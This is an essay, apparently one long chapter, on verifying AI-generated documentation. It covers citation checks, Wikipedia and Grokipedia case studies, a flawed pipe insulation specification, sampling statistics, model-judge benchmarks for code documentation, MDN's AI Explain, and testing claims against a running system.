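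Labels also seem to affect people's stated views of a text more than their response to it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals and found them about equally persuasive with an AI label, a human label or no label. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared a plain AI disclosure with explicit warnings that the system tended to flatter its users. The plain disclosure had no significant effect on how people saw the system. The explicit warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. These studies concern opinions and personal advice, so a reader who only wants a default value may behave differently, though it is not obvious why a label would work better there.

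Publishers have little reason to label AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Not disclosing it seems to avoid this loss of trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for unlabelled posts that AI had altered. It also warns that a post can seem more credible when a model adds new material, even though nobody has verified the addition.

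General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" have a different weakness, which is that most people already know this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public information campaigns. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked vague reminders of this but reacted well to wording that told them to double-check or verify the results. Some wanted to know how to check, and how often the AI was wrong.

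About 75% of the people who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes, while Ding and colleagues saw people check a citation for only 10% of answers. The two figures measure different things, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check sometimes, and people can check without using the citations. But people may also overstate a habit that sounds responsible. Of everyone who answered the question, 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the errors do not look suspicious, which is usually the case on a generated specification page. A useful warning on such a page would tell the reader what to compare, for example the default on the page with the one in the version 4.2 settings file.

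### Recognizing an AI-written document

Readers who get no label may try to work out whether a model wrote a page. Refactoring English informally tested how well readers can do this in 2026, using the handwritten design document and the two written by models. Just under 50% of participants picked out the human-written one, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. One in four judged the human-written document to be "Definitely AI".

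Readers' reasons often conflicted. Many recognized the models' documents by their verbosity, but verbosity was also the main reason people gave for mistaking the human document, the longest of the three, for a model's. Personal opinions and experience were better clues, as were unusual choices, such as a software licence that few projects use.

The survey has serious limits. Refactoring English does not report how many people answered, and the respondents were readers of a site about writing for developers, who are likely to be more attentive than most. The author removed the diagrams from all three documents because the models' diagrams revealed which documents were AI-written, so complete documents might have been easier to identify. Claude had also reviewed the handwritten version in an earlier session, and the author suspected that some of it had stayed in the model's memory. Above all,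 the survey asked who wrote each document, not whether anything in it was wrong. Errors would have been hard to check because the app was unbuilt, leaving no running system to compare the documents with.

The twelve programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, from clues such as its formal language, length and tidy structure, but they missed 39% of the incorrect answers. The 81% is not directly comparable with the survey's 50%, because the programmers chose between two answers instead of three and the model was much older. Still, the study shows that people can be good at recognizing a model's writing and miss its errors.

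A reader who knows that a model wrote a specification can stop treating its length and neat layout as evidence of care, and judge it by how accurate such documents generally are. But the reader does not know which sentences are wrong. DeepWiki and Code Wiki are open about generating their pages, yet their readers still have to check each statement.

Some of the clues to human authorship are also relevant to accuracy. An anecdote about a setting that caused trouble suggests that the writer has used the program, and five of the twelve programmers looked for tricks that only an experienced person would know. But a model will also write an anecdote if asked, as easily as it writes a table of contents.

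## Whether the cited source says what the page says

Suppose a generated page says that a program's cache entries expire after 60 minutes, and links to a file called cache.py. Anyone who wants to rely on that link needs to answer four questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it relevant, meaning that it deals with the subject of the claim?
3. Does it support the claim, so that someone who reads it can find the claim there?
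4. Is it current, and is it entitled to settle the matter?

Clicking the link shows whether the file exists, and its name suggests that it is relevant. But cache.py could be entirely about caching and never mention 60 minutes. Even if it contains that figure, it could be the wrong source because it belongs to a version nobody runs any more, or because the figure applies only during testing.

Services such as DeepWiki choose files from the repository before the model writes, so their links usually lead to real files on roughly the right subject. Checking that the file exists and covers the right subject is therefore nearly useless for testing whether it supports the sentence. The best evidence of how badly these checks can mislead comes from Wikipedia.

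### Real sources that do not contain the claim

Wiki Education trains students and other newcomers to write for Wikipedia, and its programs bring in about 19% of all new active editors on the English edition. In the first half of 2025, its staff noticed more and more text with signs of chatbot writing, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Odd formatting is easy to fix, so they wanted to know whether the text was accurate.

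Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes a check of all 3,078 new articles that had come out of the organization's programs since 2022. Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, ran them through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. Around half the staff then spent a month comparing those articles with their sources.

Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist, which was the problem Wiki Education's staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that an article cited a real, relevant-sounding source for a plausible sentence, but the source did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed would have cleared about 166 of the 178 articles, including more than 100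 that failed verification. Most of the edits that Wiki Education later reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read, and other Wikipedia editors reversed several of its proposals to delete the worst articles.

A sentence may be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. A model may have learned the fact in training and then attached the closest suitable source. Wiki Education points out that nobody can tell from the citation whether this has happened. Wikipedia's policy is to remove such a sentence, but someone who needs to know when a cache expires will still have to find the answer elsewhere.

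The two-thirds figure applies only to the articles that Pangram flagged. The staff did not review a comparison group of unflagged articles, and students who write their own text also misread sources, so the figure cannot show how much worse AI-written text is. The flagged articles may not be typical of AI-assisted writing either, because someone who used a chatbot, checked every sentence and rewrote most of them is less likely to trigger a detector than someone who pasted in the output. Wiki Education's follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), says the organization has no good way to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

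Human writing wrongly flagged as AI-written seems to be a smaller problem, at least in finished prose. Researchers used Pangram to check students' edits from 2015 until the launch of ChatGPT, and it classified all of them as human. Pangram made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, however.

The review also counted articles rather than claims, and Wiki Education does not say how many sentences had to fail for an article to fail. Newcomers wrote the articles with the chatbots of 2022 to 2025, perhaps often without giving the chatbot the sources. A service that gives a current model the actual files should do better, so the review is no basis for assuming that two-thirds of DeepWiki's pages fail this way. But a sentence on a generated site can still fail in the same way, and with a link beside it, it will look as credible as a sentence the source supports.

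Wiki Education now treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to check a text, not as proof of who wrote it. Staff remove the flagged text from the live article and ask its author to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it came from. Authors who can do this may restore the text. This directly tests whether the sources support the claims, and it would work equally well on text a person wrote.

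### Grokipedia's citations

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's AI company launched on 27 October 2025. Many of its articles are labeled "Fact-checked by Grok", the company's chatbot. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, compared some of them with the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Much of the text was identical, and most of the problems were in what Grokipedia had added or left out.

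The article on the Canadian singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with an added line saying that her father died in May 2021. The citation for that line led to a real ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, but Vice published it in 2017, when her father was still alive, so it does not mention his death. A reader could have rejected the citation from the date alone.

Grokipedia's article on the "culminating point", an idea in military theory, named the right author, Carl von Clausewitz, but the wrong chapter of his book. A reader who opened that chapter would have to mark the claim as not found, although the support was elsewhere in the book. Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96% match for Wikipedia's but omitted all 22 of Wikipedia's references, so readers had no sources to check.

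The references for the song "Hello" by Adele included several Instagram videos with second-hand commentary from people who did not say where they got it. A video like that may contain the sentence it is cited for, but it is not reliable enough to establish that the claim is true. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study that compared Grokipedia with a full copy of Wikipedia, found this problem on a much larger scale. Grokipedia cites many more sources than Wikipedia does that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" or have blacklisted, including dozens of citations to sites like Stormfront and Infowars. Wikipedia's editors are hardly neutral judges of a rival, but outside scholars' ratings of source quality gave a similar result.

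PolitiFact chose which articles to examine, so its examples do not give an error rate. The first version of its report also mistakenly said that Grokipedia was wrong about when the Nobel Prize in Physics is presented during the ceremony. Physics traditionally comes first, as Grokipedia had said, and PolitiFact removed the criticism and published a correction on 5 December 2025. Someone who marks a claim as wrong needs a source just as much as the person who made the claim.

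### A specification for pipe insulation

Building specifications cite many numbered standards, which makes them unusually easy to check. The National Insulation Association (NIA), a trade body, used a short prompt to ask an AI tool for a specification for insulating pipes that carry chilled water at 44°F (about 7°C) through an air-conditioned interior. NIA's *Bad Specs*, published in June 2026, prints a condensed version of the answer and reviews it with help from the association's technical committee. Each of the four lines in the condensed specification has a different problem, and the review's comments on two of those lines have problems too.

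The tool specified flexible elastomeric foam, a rubbery insulation, according to "ASTM C534-19", the 2019 edition of a technical standard published by ASTM International. NIA correctly objected that the standard covers both sheets and tubes, and that the specification should state which to use. Clause 4.1 of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Preformed Flexible Elastomeric Cellular Thermal Insulation* (2023) requires anyone who refers to the standard to give both a type and a grade, and the tool gave neither.

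But NIA then says that sheets are Type I and tubes are Type II, and that a specification for pipes should require Type II. Clause 4.2 and ASTM's 2008 edition both label tubes Type I and sheets Type II. Both texts are marked-up comparisons with the previous edition, which ASTM warns are not the official standard, but it would be strange for both to have the labels backwards. A contractor who followed NIA's correction exactly would order flat sheets. The edition is also out of date, since ASTM's most recent version is from 2026.

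The tool specified insulation 1 inch thick on all pipes up to 4 inches in size, without citing a source. NIA replied that ASHRAE 90.1, an energy standard for buildings, may require considerably more, depending on the pipe size, the water temperature and the climate zone. The prompt did not mention a climate zone, so 1 inch could comply in some buildings but not others. Somebody has to look up the requirement for the actual project.

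Cold pipes need a vapour retarder, a layer that keeps out water vapour that would otherwise condense on them. The tool specified a factory-applied one according to ASTM C921. NIA called this "a hallucinated misapplication of a real standard number", saying that C921 covers jacketing materials, not the performance required of a vapour retarder on this kind of foam.

The citation seems more relevant than NIA allowed. The abstract of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Determining the Properties of Jacketing Materials for Thermal Insulation* includes jackets "applied as vapor retarders", and its list of properties includes permeance, which measures how easily vapour gets through. A worse defect, which NIA does not mention, is that ASTM withdrew C921 in 2021. An old standard can still be the right one if a contract or building code names it, but anyone writing a new specification would need a reason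 to choose it.

The last line called for an "SSL" jacket, again according to C921, but gave no maximum permeance. NIA gives 0.02 perms as the typical limit for cold pipes. Without a limit, an inspector has nothing to compare the installed jacket with, so the line is too vague to be a specification, even with a better citation.

This was one answer from one unnamed tool, so it doesn't show how often such tools make mistakes. The reviewers knew the subject well, but they also made a mistake, reversing two labels that anyone could have copied correctly from clause 4.2.

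### Checking a page claim by claim

The basic procedure is the same for an encyclopedia article, a building specification and a software manual. The checker splits the page into claims, opens the exact line or clause that should support each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. The checker ranks the claims by how much harm an error in each would cause.

In the file-sharing example, the sentence "The server must delete unused links after 72 hours and returns error 410 to later visitors" cites only one file. Suppose the code in that file deletes every shared link 72 hours after creation, whether or not anyone has used it, and contains nothing about later visitors.

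| Claim | In the linked file | Mark | Cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server deletes links after 72 hours | A limit of 72 hours from creation | Supported | High: private files could stay open to strangers |
| It deletes only unused links | A rule that deletes all links | Contradicted | High: customers lose links they are still using |
| Later visitors get error 410 | Nothing | Not found | Low: visitors see a different error |
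| The 72-hour limit is a requirement | Nothing | Not found | High for a developer who wants to change it |

A hurried checker would open the file, see the number 72 and approve the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into separate claims prevents this, because the checker then has to find evidence for "unused" and "must" as well.

The next step depends on the mark. When a source contradicts a claim, the checker has to decide which is wrong, based on whether the page is meant to describe the system or prescribe how it should behave. When the claim is not found, the checker looks where the answer should be, which for error 410 is the code that handles visitors' requests. If the evidence isn't there either, the page should drop the claim or say it is unconfirmed. The file could never show that the limit is a requirement, so the checker has to ask the maintainers or find a record of their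 decision.

Copying out the words that support each claim, as Wiki Education asks its authors to do, lets the next checker compare two short passages without searching a long file again. It also stops people from marking claims from memory, which may be how NIA's reviewers swapped the types.

This checking is slow. Wiki Education estimates that its staff would spend far more time trying to verify AI-written articles than they would have spent researching and writing the articles themselves. Few people will do that for a forty-page site that took ten minutes to generate, so the checker should first check every claim about security, payments, deleting data or anything else that is hard to undo. A random sample of the other claims may have to do.

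### How much a sample can tell

Suppose a page makes 200 claims and each is 97% likely to be right. The expected number of errors is 200 × 0.03, or 6. This holds even if the errors tend to come in groups.

Suppose that 5% of the claims on a large site are wrong and a checker picks 20 at random. Each has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The checker therefore finds at least one error about 64% of the time, and otherwise may conclude that the site is fine.

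A longer run of clean checks gives better evidence. If 5% of the claims were wrong, the chance of 60 clean checks in a row would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. After 60 clean checks, a checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* clean checks. For 20 checks the limit is 15%, so 20 clean checks rule out only a fairly bad site.

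"95% confidence" means that a site with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than once in twenty attempts. It does not mean that the site has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how good such sites usually are.

These calculations assume that every claim is equally likely to be chosen and that one draw does not affect the next. Checking the first 20 claims on the page breaks the first assumption, since introductions tend to contain easy material. Checking 60 claims on a single page is worse, because if all the site's mistakes about the wrong build system are on a different page, the checker will see none of them. Drawing individual claims at random from the whole site avoids this, even when the errors cluster. On a single page of 200 claims, the draws affect each other slightly, because nobody checks the same claim twice. If 10 of those claims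 are wrong, a checker who draws 20 will find at least one error 66% of the time instead of 64%.

The calculation also holds only if the checker recognizes every error, which is optimistic. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions missed about four wrong answers in ten. Somebody with the source open should do better, but a checker who missed four errors in ten would have a 46% chance of catching at least one error in 20 checks, not 64%.

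Sampling is a poor way to find one particular error. If a page of 200 claims has a single dangerous mistake, checking 60 at random will find it only 30% of the time. If it has two, the checker would need to check 155 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checker should therefore check every claim where a mistake would be dangerous and sample only from the rest. The sample's result then applies only to the claims it was drawn from.

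### What a page should record

Omega8 learned to ask for evidence after AI agents wrote faulty documentation for BOA, its software for hosting Drupal and Backdrop websites. BOA's documentation had accumulated gaps over roughly 16 years. According to TheDropTimes' *Omega8 Reassesses AI Agents After BOA Documentation Errors* (2026), the company set Claude Code to fill them, using a feature that divides a large task among AI agents working in parallel. The first run, with Claude Opus 4.8, produced documentation that looked complete but was badly structured. A later pass with a newer model, Fable 5, found nonexistent variables in it, along with misreadings of the code and descriptions of logic that BOA did not contain.

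Omega8 then changed its workflow to require claims in the documentation to cite the code they described. This should work very well against invented variables, because a variable that doesn't exist has no line to cite, and a simple program can check whether a name appears in a file. It works less well against misreadings, because a model can misread a line and still cite it correctly. The Wikipedia articles were full of citations like that. Somebody still has to read the line or have a model judge do it, and the judge will make some errors too.

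Omega8's account gives no error counts from before or after the change. The company also thought Fable 5 did substantially better than Opus 4.8 on this work, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new rule rather than the new model.

The report on Omega8 also needs checking. TheDropTimes discloses that it used AI to produce the article. The text dates Omega8's blog post to 19 August 2026, but the reference at the end dates it to 19 September, which is impossible because the article came out on 4 September. Checking a document for contradictions takes a minute and sometimes reveals an error before the checker opens any sources.

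References to code are most useful when they include the version. If a developer adds ten lines near the top of a file, a link to line 118 will lead to different code, and a reader may then mark a correct claim as not found. A link to line 118 in version 4.2 will still lead to the code the writer was describing. The same applies to standards, where "ASTM C534, 2023 edition, clause 4.2" is much harder to get wrong than "ASTM C534".

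The page should also record who or what checked each claim, against which source, and when. "Fact-checked by Grok" gives only the checker's name, not whether Grok opened the 2017 song ranking or any other source. If the same model wrote and checked the page, the page should record that too, because a model that misread a function once may well misread it the same way again. Corrections also need dates. PolitiFact's readers can see what it got wrong and when it fixed the mistake, while Tuquero found that Grokipedia gave readers no way to see what edits had been made.

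Publishers are least likely to include a list of what nobody checked. For the file-sharing page, a useful record could be as short as this: "This page describes version 4.2. A maintainer checked the 72-hour limit against line 118 of the settings file on 3 March. Nobody has checked the error code or confirmed that the limit is a requirement." With that record, a customer can rely on the page for how long a link lasts, and a developer who wants to change the limit knows to ask first whether it is a requirement.

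## What documentation quality scores measure

Checking claims by hand is too slow for comparing several generators across dozens of projects, so researchers use model judges, which are language models that grade text from other language models. The result is often a single percentage, which is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

A documentation quality score can measure coverage, truthfulness or helpfulness. Coverage is how much of the necessary material a page includes. Truthfulness is how many of its claims are correct. Helpfulness is whether readers can use the page to do what they came to do. A page that correctly lists every function's inputs doesn't help someone who doesn't know which function to call. Installation instructions can work and still give a false reason for one of the steps.

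### How CodeWikiBench grades a site

Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, published a test called CodeWikiBench together with their own open-source generator, CodeWiki. (CodeWiki, written as one word, is not Google's Code Wiki.)

The test first has three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2) each turn a project's official documentation into a rubric, which is a checklist arranged like a tree. It then combines the three rubrics into one. Broad subjects divide into narrower ones and then into specific requirements, with weights for their importance. For example, the rubric for a program called RAGFlow has "Document Processing Engine" as a broad subject and "DeepDoc Visual Parser for complex layouts" as a requirement under it.

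Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT OSS 120B and Kimi K2) then search the generated pages for each requirement. Each judge gives a requirement 1 if the pages cover it adequately and 0 if they don't, with a brief reason. The judges use only the pages and the rubric, not the code.

A requirement's score is the average of the three votes, and a subject's score is the weighted average of everything directly under it. Suppose a subject has three requirements, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. All three judges accept the first, two accept the second, and none accepts the third. The subject's score is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.67 + 1 × 0) / 5, or about 73%. The same calculation is repeated up the tree until the whole site has one score.

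Across seven projects, CodeWiki averaged 68.79% and DeepWiki 64.06%, a difference of 4.73 points. Two open-source alternatives scored 50.05% and 47.13%. CodeWiki beat DeepWiki on five projects and lost on the two written mainly in C and C++. On Puppeteer, a tool for controlling web browsers, CodeWiki scored 83.00% against DeepWiki's 64.46%, and without that project its average lead shrinks to 2.4 points. Even the full lead could be due to chance. By a paired t-test, two equally good generators would differ by at least that much on seven projects about 15% of the time.

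Each score also has a plus-or-minus figure, which averages 3.84 points for CodeWiki. This figure measures only how much the three judges disagreed with each other, although it looks like a margin of error. If all three wrongly accepted every requirement, it would be zero.

### What 68.79% is a percentage of

The 68.79% is a weighted share of requirements, not of sentences, so it does not mean that 68.79% of what CodeWiki writes is true. A false sentence does not affect the score if it is unrelated to every requirement, and it can even raise the score if it is about a subject that a requirement covers.

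Suppose the file-sharing service's official documentation yields five requirements for a page on shared links, and the three judges agree on all five.

| The page should explain | Weight | What the generated page says | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to create a link | 3 | Press "Share" and copy the address | 1 |
| When links expire | 3 | 72 hours after creation | 1 |
| How to add a password | 2 | Open the link's settings | 1 |
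| How to cancel a link | 2 | Press "Cancel", and the link stops working at once | 1 |
| The largest file allowed | 1 | Nothing | 0 |

The page scores 10 out of 11, or 91%, but it wrongly says that a cancelled link has stopped working. The service keeps extra copies of shared files to speed up downloads and clears them only once a day, so a cancelled link can keep working for up to 24 hours. Someone who has sent the company payroll to the wrong address will press "Cancel", read that the link has stopped working, and not warn anyone. That false sentence earned the page 2 of its 10 points. A page that correctly explained only how to create a link would score 27%.

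Judges can reject a statement that contradicts the rubric, so the test catches some errors. But a requirement that only names a topic, like the one about RAGFlow's visual parser, gives a judge no facts to compare with the page.

Because the rubric comes from the official documentation, it is out of date whenever the documentation is. A generated page also gets no credit for explaining something the official documentation leaves out, even though readers may need that explanation most. According to the instructions for running the test (FSoft-AI4Code's *CodeWikiBench*), the official documentation comes from a folder in the project's own repository, so a generator that reads the whole repository may have read the text behind the rubric. DeepWiki often rewords existing documentation, so some of its score may reward paraphrasing.

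### Grading claims against the code

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, measure truthfulness in a way much closer to a manual check. They remove headings, diagrams and code samples from a page, and a model splits the remaining text into claims. For each claim, the test retrieves the function and the code it depends on if the page describes a function, or the files that match the names in the claim if the page describes the whole repository. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marks the claim as consistent with the code, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.

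The marks produce two scores. Consistency is the share of relevant claims that agree with the code, and relevance is the share of all claims that are relevant. Truthfulness is the product of the two, which for a single page equals the share of all claims that the judge marked consistent. If a page has 100 claims, of which 75 are consistent, 15 inconsistent and 10 irrelevant, its consistency is 75/90, its relevance is 90/100, and its truthfulness is 75/100.

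The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each section's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They tested their own generator, MemDocAgent, and existing ones on 20 Python projects. One of the other generators, RepoAgent, writes a separate entry for each function or class.

| Generator | Model that wrote the pages | Consistency | Relevance | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
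|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWiki | Not public | 0.815 | 0.935 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| CodeWiki | Qwen3-Coder | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.772 | 0.628 |
| CodeWiki | GPT-5-mini | 0.847 | 0.771 | 0.653 | 0.708 |
| RepoAgent | GPT-5-mini | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.850 | 0.449 |
| MemDocAgent | GPT-5-mini | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.952 | 0.800 |

DeepWiki's scores imply that the judge found about 17% of its claims inconsistent with the code and another 6 or 7% irrelevant. This is probably the closest thing to a published error rate for DeepWiki, though its accuracy depends on how often the judge was right.

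Systems that scored higher on helpfulness often scored lower on truthfulness. RepoAgent scored higher than DeepWiki on truthfulness but much lower on helpfulness. When CodeWiki used GPT-5-mini instead of Qwen3-Coder, its helpfulness rose from 0.628 to 0.708 while its truthfulness fell from 0.772 to 0.653. A team that chose between the two models by helpfulness alone would have picked GPT-5-mini, which produced more false or irrelevant claims.

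CodeWiki with GPT-5-mini also scored higher than DeepWiki on consistency but lower on truthfulness, because the judge marked so many of its claims irrelevant. A claim marked irrelevant may be padding, or it may be a true statement about something the retrieved code doesn't show, such as why the maintainers chose a setting. Consistency is therefore the better measure of how often a page contradicts the code.

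Even coverage depends on what the test counts. *Remember Your Trace* counts how many of the important names in the code appear on the pages. DeepWiki covered 84% of them, while CodeWiki covered 47% or 58%, depending on the model. CodeWikiBench ranked CodeWiki above DeepWiki. The two tests used different projects, and CodeWiki used a different model in each, so the results don't contradict each other. A page can also mention a name without explaining it, and DeepWiki had more chances to mention names because it produced 404 pages to CodeWiki's 80.

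MemDocAgent's high scores also call for some caution. As it writes, it grades its own drafts for consistency, completeness and helpfulness, and revises those that score too low. These revisions may well improve the pages, but they also optimize them for criteria very similar to the test's.

None of the helpfulness ratings came from people trying to use the pages, but the researchers did test one practical use. They deleted the contents of 312 functions, gave a model the documentation and the first line of each function, and had it write the rest. They ran 564 existing tests on the results. With MemDocAgent's documentation, written by Qwen3-Coder, the first attempt passed about 46% of the time. Some generated documentation did better than the projects' own notes on the functions, which the researchers attribute to the notes being short. This is good evidence that documentation helps a model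 rewrite a function, but a person who wants to know which setting to change needs something different from it.

### When judges agree

In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had eight models document PyMedPhys, an open-source medical physics library. Four judges then scored the results from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. The paper reports high agreement between the judges and little disagreement about the ranking, but gives no statistic for either, so readers can't tell how closely the judges agreed.

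The judges came from the same four model families as the writers: Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Two Gemini models took the top two places with 4.68 and 4.65, well ahead of the next model's 3.70. They may have deserved those scores, but the published figures are averages over all the judges, so readers can't check whether the Gemini judge favoured its own family.

The formula for the final score is also a poor guide to truthfulness. Accuracy and faithfulness to the code count for a lot, but the separate hallucination score has a weight of only 5%, which the formula then doubles, so hallucination can change the final score by about half a point at most. Section length can matter far more. If a document would otherwise score 0.75 out of 1, its final score rises to 4.6 out of 5 when its sections average 150 words and falls to 3.1 when they average 40.

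The hallucination score may count in the wrong direction. Ghrab and colleagues treat GPT-4.1-nano's low score of 1.23 as a sign of serious factual problems, but the printed formula reverses the scale before adding the result to the total, so a low score raises the total more than a high one.

Even a precise agreement figure would not show that the judges were right. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept a given false claim only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same claims, they will agree perfectly but still accept a false claim 20% of the time, as often as one judge would alone.

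Judge and writer models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, and a function name that misleads one model is likely to mislead another. For example, a judge without access to the code would probably accept the false description of Claude Code's /stickers command.

The studies guard against this to different degrees. *Remember Your Trace* shows its judge the code, and the judge is a different model from those that wrote the pages for MemDocAgent and the open-source generators. Hoang and colleagues also kept Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote CodeWiki's pages, out of the judging, but it helped write the rubric and so had some influence over which subjects counted. Kimi K2 both helped write the rubric and judged the pages. The researchers acknowledge that no one has thoroughly checked the rubrics by hand.

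### How closely judges match people

Ghrab and colleagues did not compare their judges with people at all, and they name the lack of expert review as a key limitation.

In a pilot study, Hoang and colleagues asked a business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer to compare CodeWiki's and DeepWiki's pages for three projects without knowing which tool had produced which. They preferred CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons. Random choices would favor CodeWiki at least that often about 9% of the time. The pilot also included only projects on which CodeWiki had the higher automated score. A harder test would have included one of the two projects on which DeepWiki scored higher, to see whether people agreed with the automated scores there too.

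The human check in *Remember Your Trace* tested MemDocAgent's own checking step. Three of the researchers marked 50 documents as pass or fail. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The checking step reached the same verdict as the researchers on 94% of the documents. The published figures imply that it wrongly passed one document and wrongly failed two. These results are evidence that the checking step works, but they are not evidence about Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced the truthfulness scores in the table.

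*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using an earlier method that the truthfulness test draws on. ChatGPT wrote summaries of 2,055 functions, each with at least one deliberately false sentence. People rated how well each summary matched the code, and the researchers compared these ratings with scores from several automatic methods.

The correlation between a plain model judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.42 for Python and 0.39 for Java, where 1 would be a perfect match. ReFEree, which checks every sentence for four kinds of error and looks up related code, reached 0.50 for Python and 0.52 for Java. Without the related code, it reached 0.43 and 0.47. An older method, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person, had a correlation of 0.05 for Python.

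A correlation of 0.5 means the automatic scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings. That may be good enough for comparing generators over thousands of documents, if the judge's errors don't favour one of them, but it is too weak for deciding whether to trust a particular page. The true agreement with human judgment could also be lower, because three models proposed each human rating before people reviewed it, and the reviewers may have left some of the models' mistakes in place.

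People don't always agree with each other either. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge* found that agreement between people who assessed proposed code fixes had a kappa of only 0.307. Agreement improved significantly once they shared a good rubric. A comparison with people is therefore most informative when they have clear instructions and can see the code.

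### MDN's AI Explain

An early dispute over one model grading another began at MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. In June 2023, MDN introduced two features based on language models. AI Help answered questions using MDN's articles, and AI Explain was a button that explained the code examples on a page. TechSpot's *Mozilla's AI Help infects web documentation with GPT hallucinations* described the resulting complaints as about AI Help, but the grading experiment involved AI Explain.

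According to MDN's *Reflections on AI Explain*, the team had GPT-3.5 explain all 25,820 code examples on the site. GPT-4 then labelled each explanation accurate, somewhat inaccurate or incorrect. Staff checked a random sample of those it had not rated highly, along with explanations of common examples and likely problem cases. The team concluded that the explanations were helpful often enough to release the feature.

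MDN switched off AI Explain after 65 hours, following a complaint that its output was incorrect and misleading, which attracted 1,287 upvotes. Of the 11 bad explanations users had posted, four involved web features introduced after GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021. GPT-4's training data ended at about the same time, so it was poorly suited to detecting such errors. MDN also attributed four of the 11 to a late change in the version of GPT-3.5, so most of the testing had used a different model from the one readers got.

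Readers' votes had shown little sign of a problem. Of the few responses that received a vote, 68.9% were marked helpful, only slightly below MDN's usual 70% to 75% for its features. But the feature was meant for beginners, who often can't tell whether an explanation is true.

Ultrabenosaurus, in *New questions from the Postmortem Article*, asked MDN why it had trusted a second model's labels, and why it had not also reviewed the explanations that GPT-4 called accurate. Leaving those out was a serious gap in the test. Reviewing the explanations a judge rejects can show that it is too strict, but the false explanations it misses are among those it accepts. If GPT-4 had accepted 20,000 explanations and 5% were wrong, 1,000 false explanations would have passed. Even a random sample of 60 accepted explanations would very likely have included at least one of them.

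## Testing a specification against the running system

A checker can confirm that a default value is five by reading a file, but must run the program to test a claim about its behavior. The checker works out what result the claim implies, sets up the conditions it mentions, runs the system and compares the actual result with the expected one. Working out the expected result can be the hardest part, because ordinary sentences often imply less than they seem to.

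### A client that retries three times

Suppose an AI-generated page describes a client, a program that requests things from a server, and says, "After a server error, the client retries up to three times." A tester wants to know whether this is true of version 4.2 of the client with its default settings.

The prediction depends on what "three times" counts. A server that always fails will receive four requests if it counts retries (the original and three repeats), but only three if it counts attempts. The tester writes down both numbers before running anything, because it is easy to see a result and decide that the sentence meant that all along.

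Real servers rarely fail on demand, so the tester writes a dummy server of perhaps twenty lines. It answers every request with error 503, the web's standard code for a temporarily unavailable service, and logs each request's time and type. The tester then has the client send a GET request, which reads data from the server, and a POST request, which submits new data, such as an order.

| Request type | Requests received | Seconds after the first request |
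|---|---|---|
| GET | 4 | 0, 1, 3, 7 |
| POST | 1 | 0 |

The client retries GET requests three times, making four attempts in total. It waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds between them, which the page didn't mention. It doesn't retry the POST request at all, which is consistent with the page because "up to three" includes zero. That may be sensible, since a server can record an order and then fail, and a retry would place the order twice. But someone who relied on the page would expect the client to resend a failed order, and might lose the order as a result.

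A server that always fails can't show whether the client stops once a request succeeds, so the tester writes a second dummy server that fails twice and then answers normally. It receives exactly three GET requests. The tester can now replace the sentence with this: "When a GET request gets error 503, the client repeats it after 1 second, then after 2 more seconds, then after 4 more, and stops as soon as one succeeds. It does not repeat POST requests."

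The new sentence doesn't cover error 500 or a server that never answers, because the tester tried neither. Measuring the waiting times also takes several runs, because many clients vary them at random so that thousands of clients don't all retry at the same moment.

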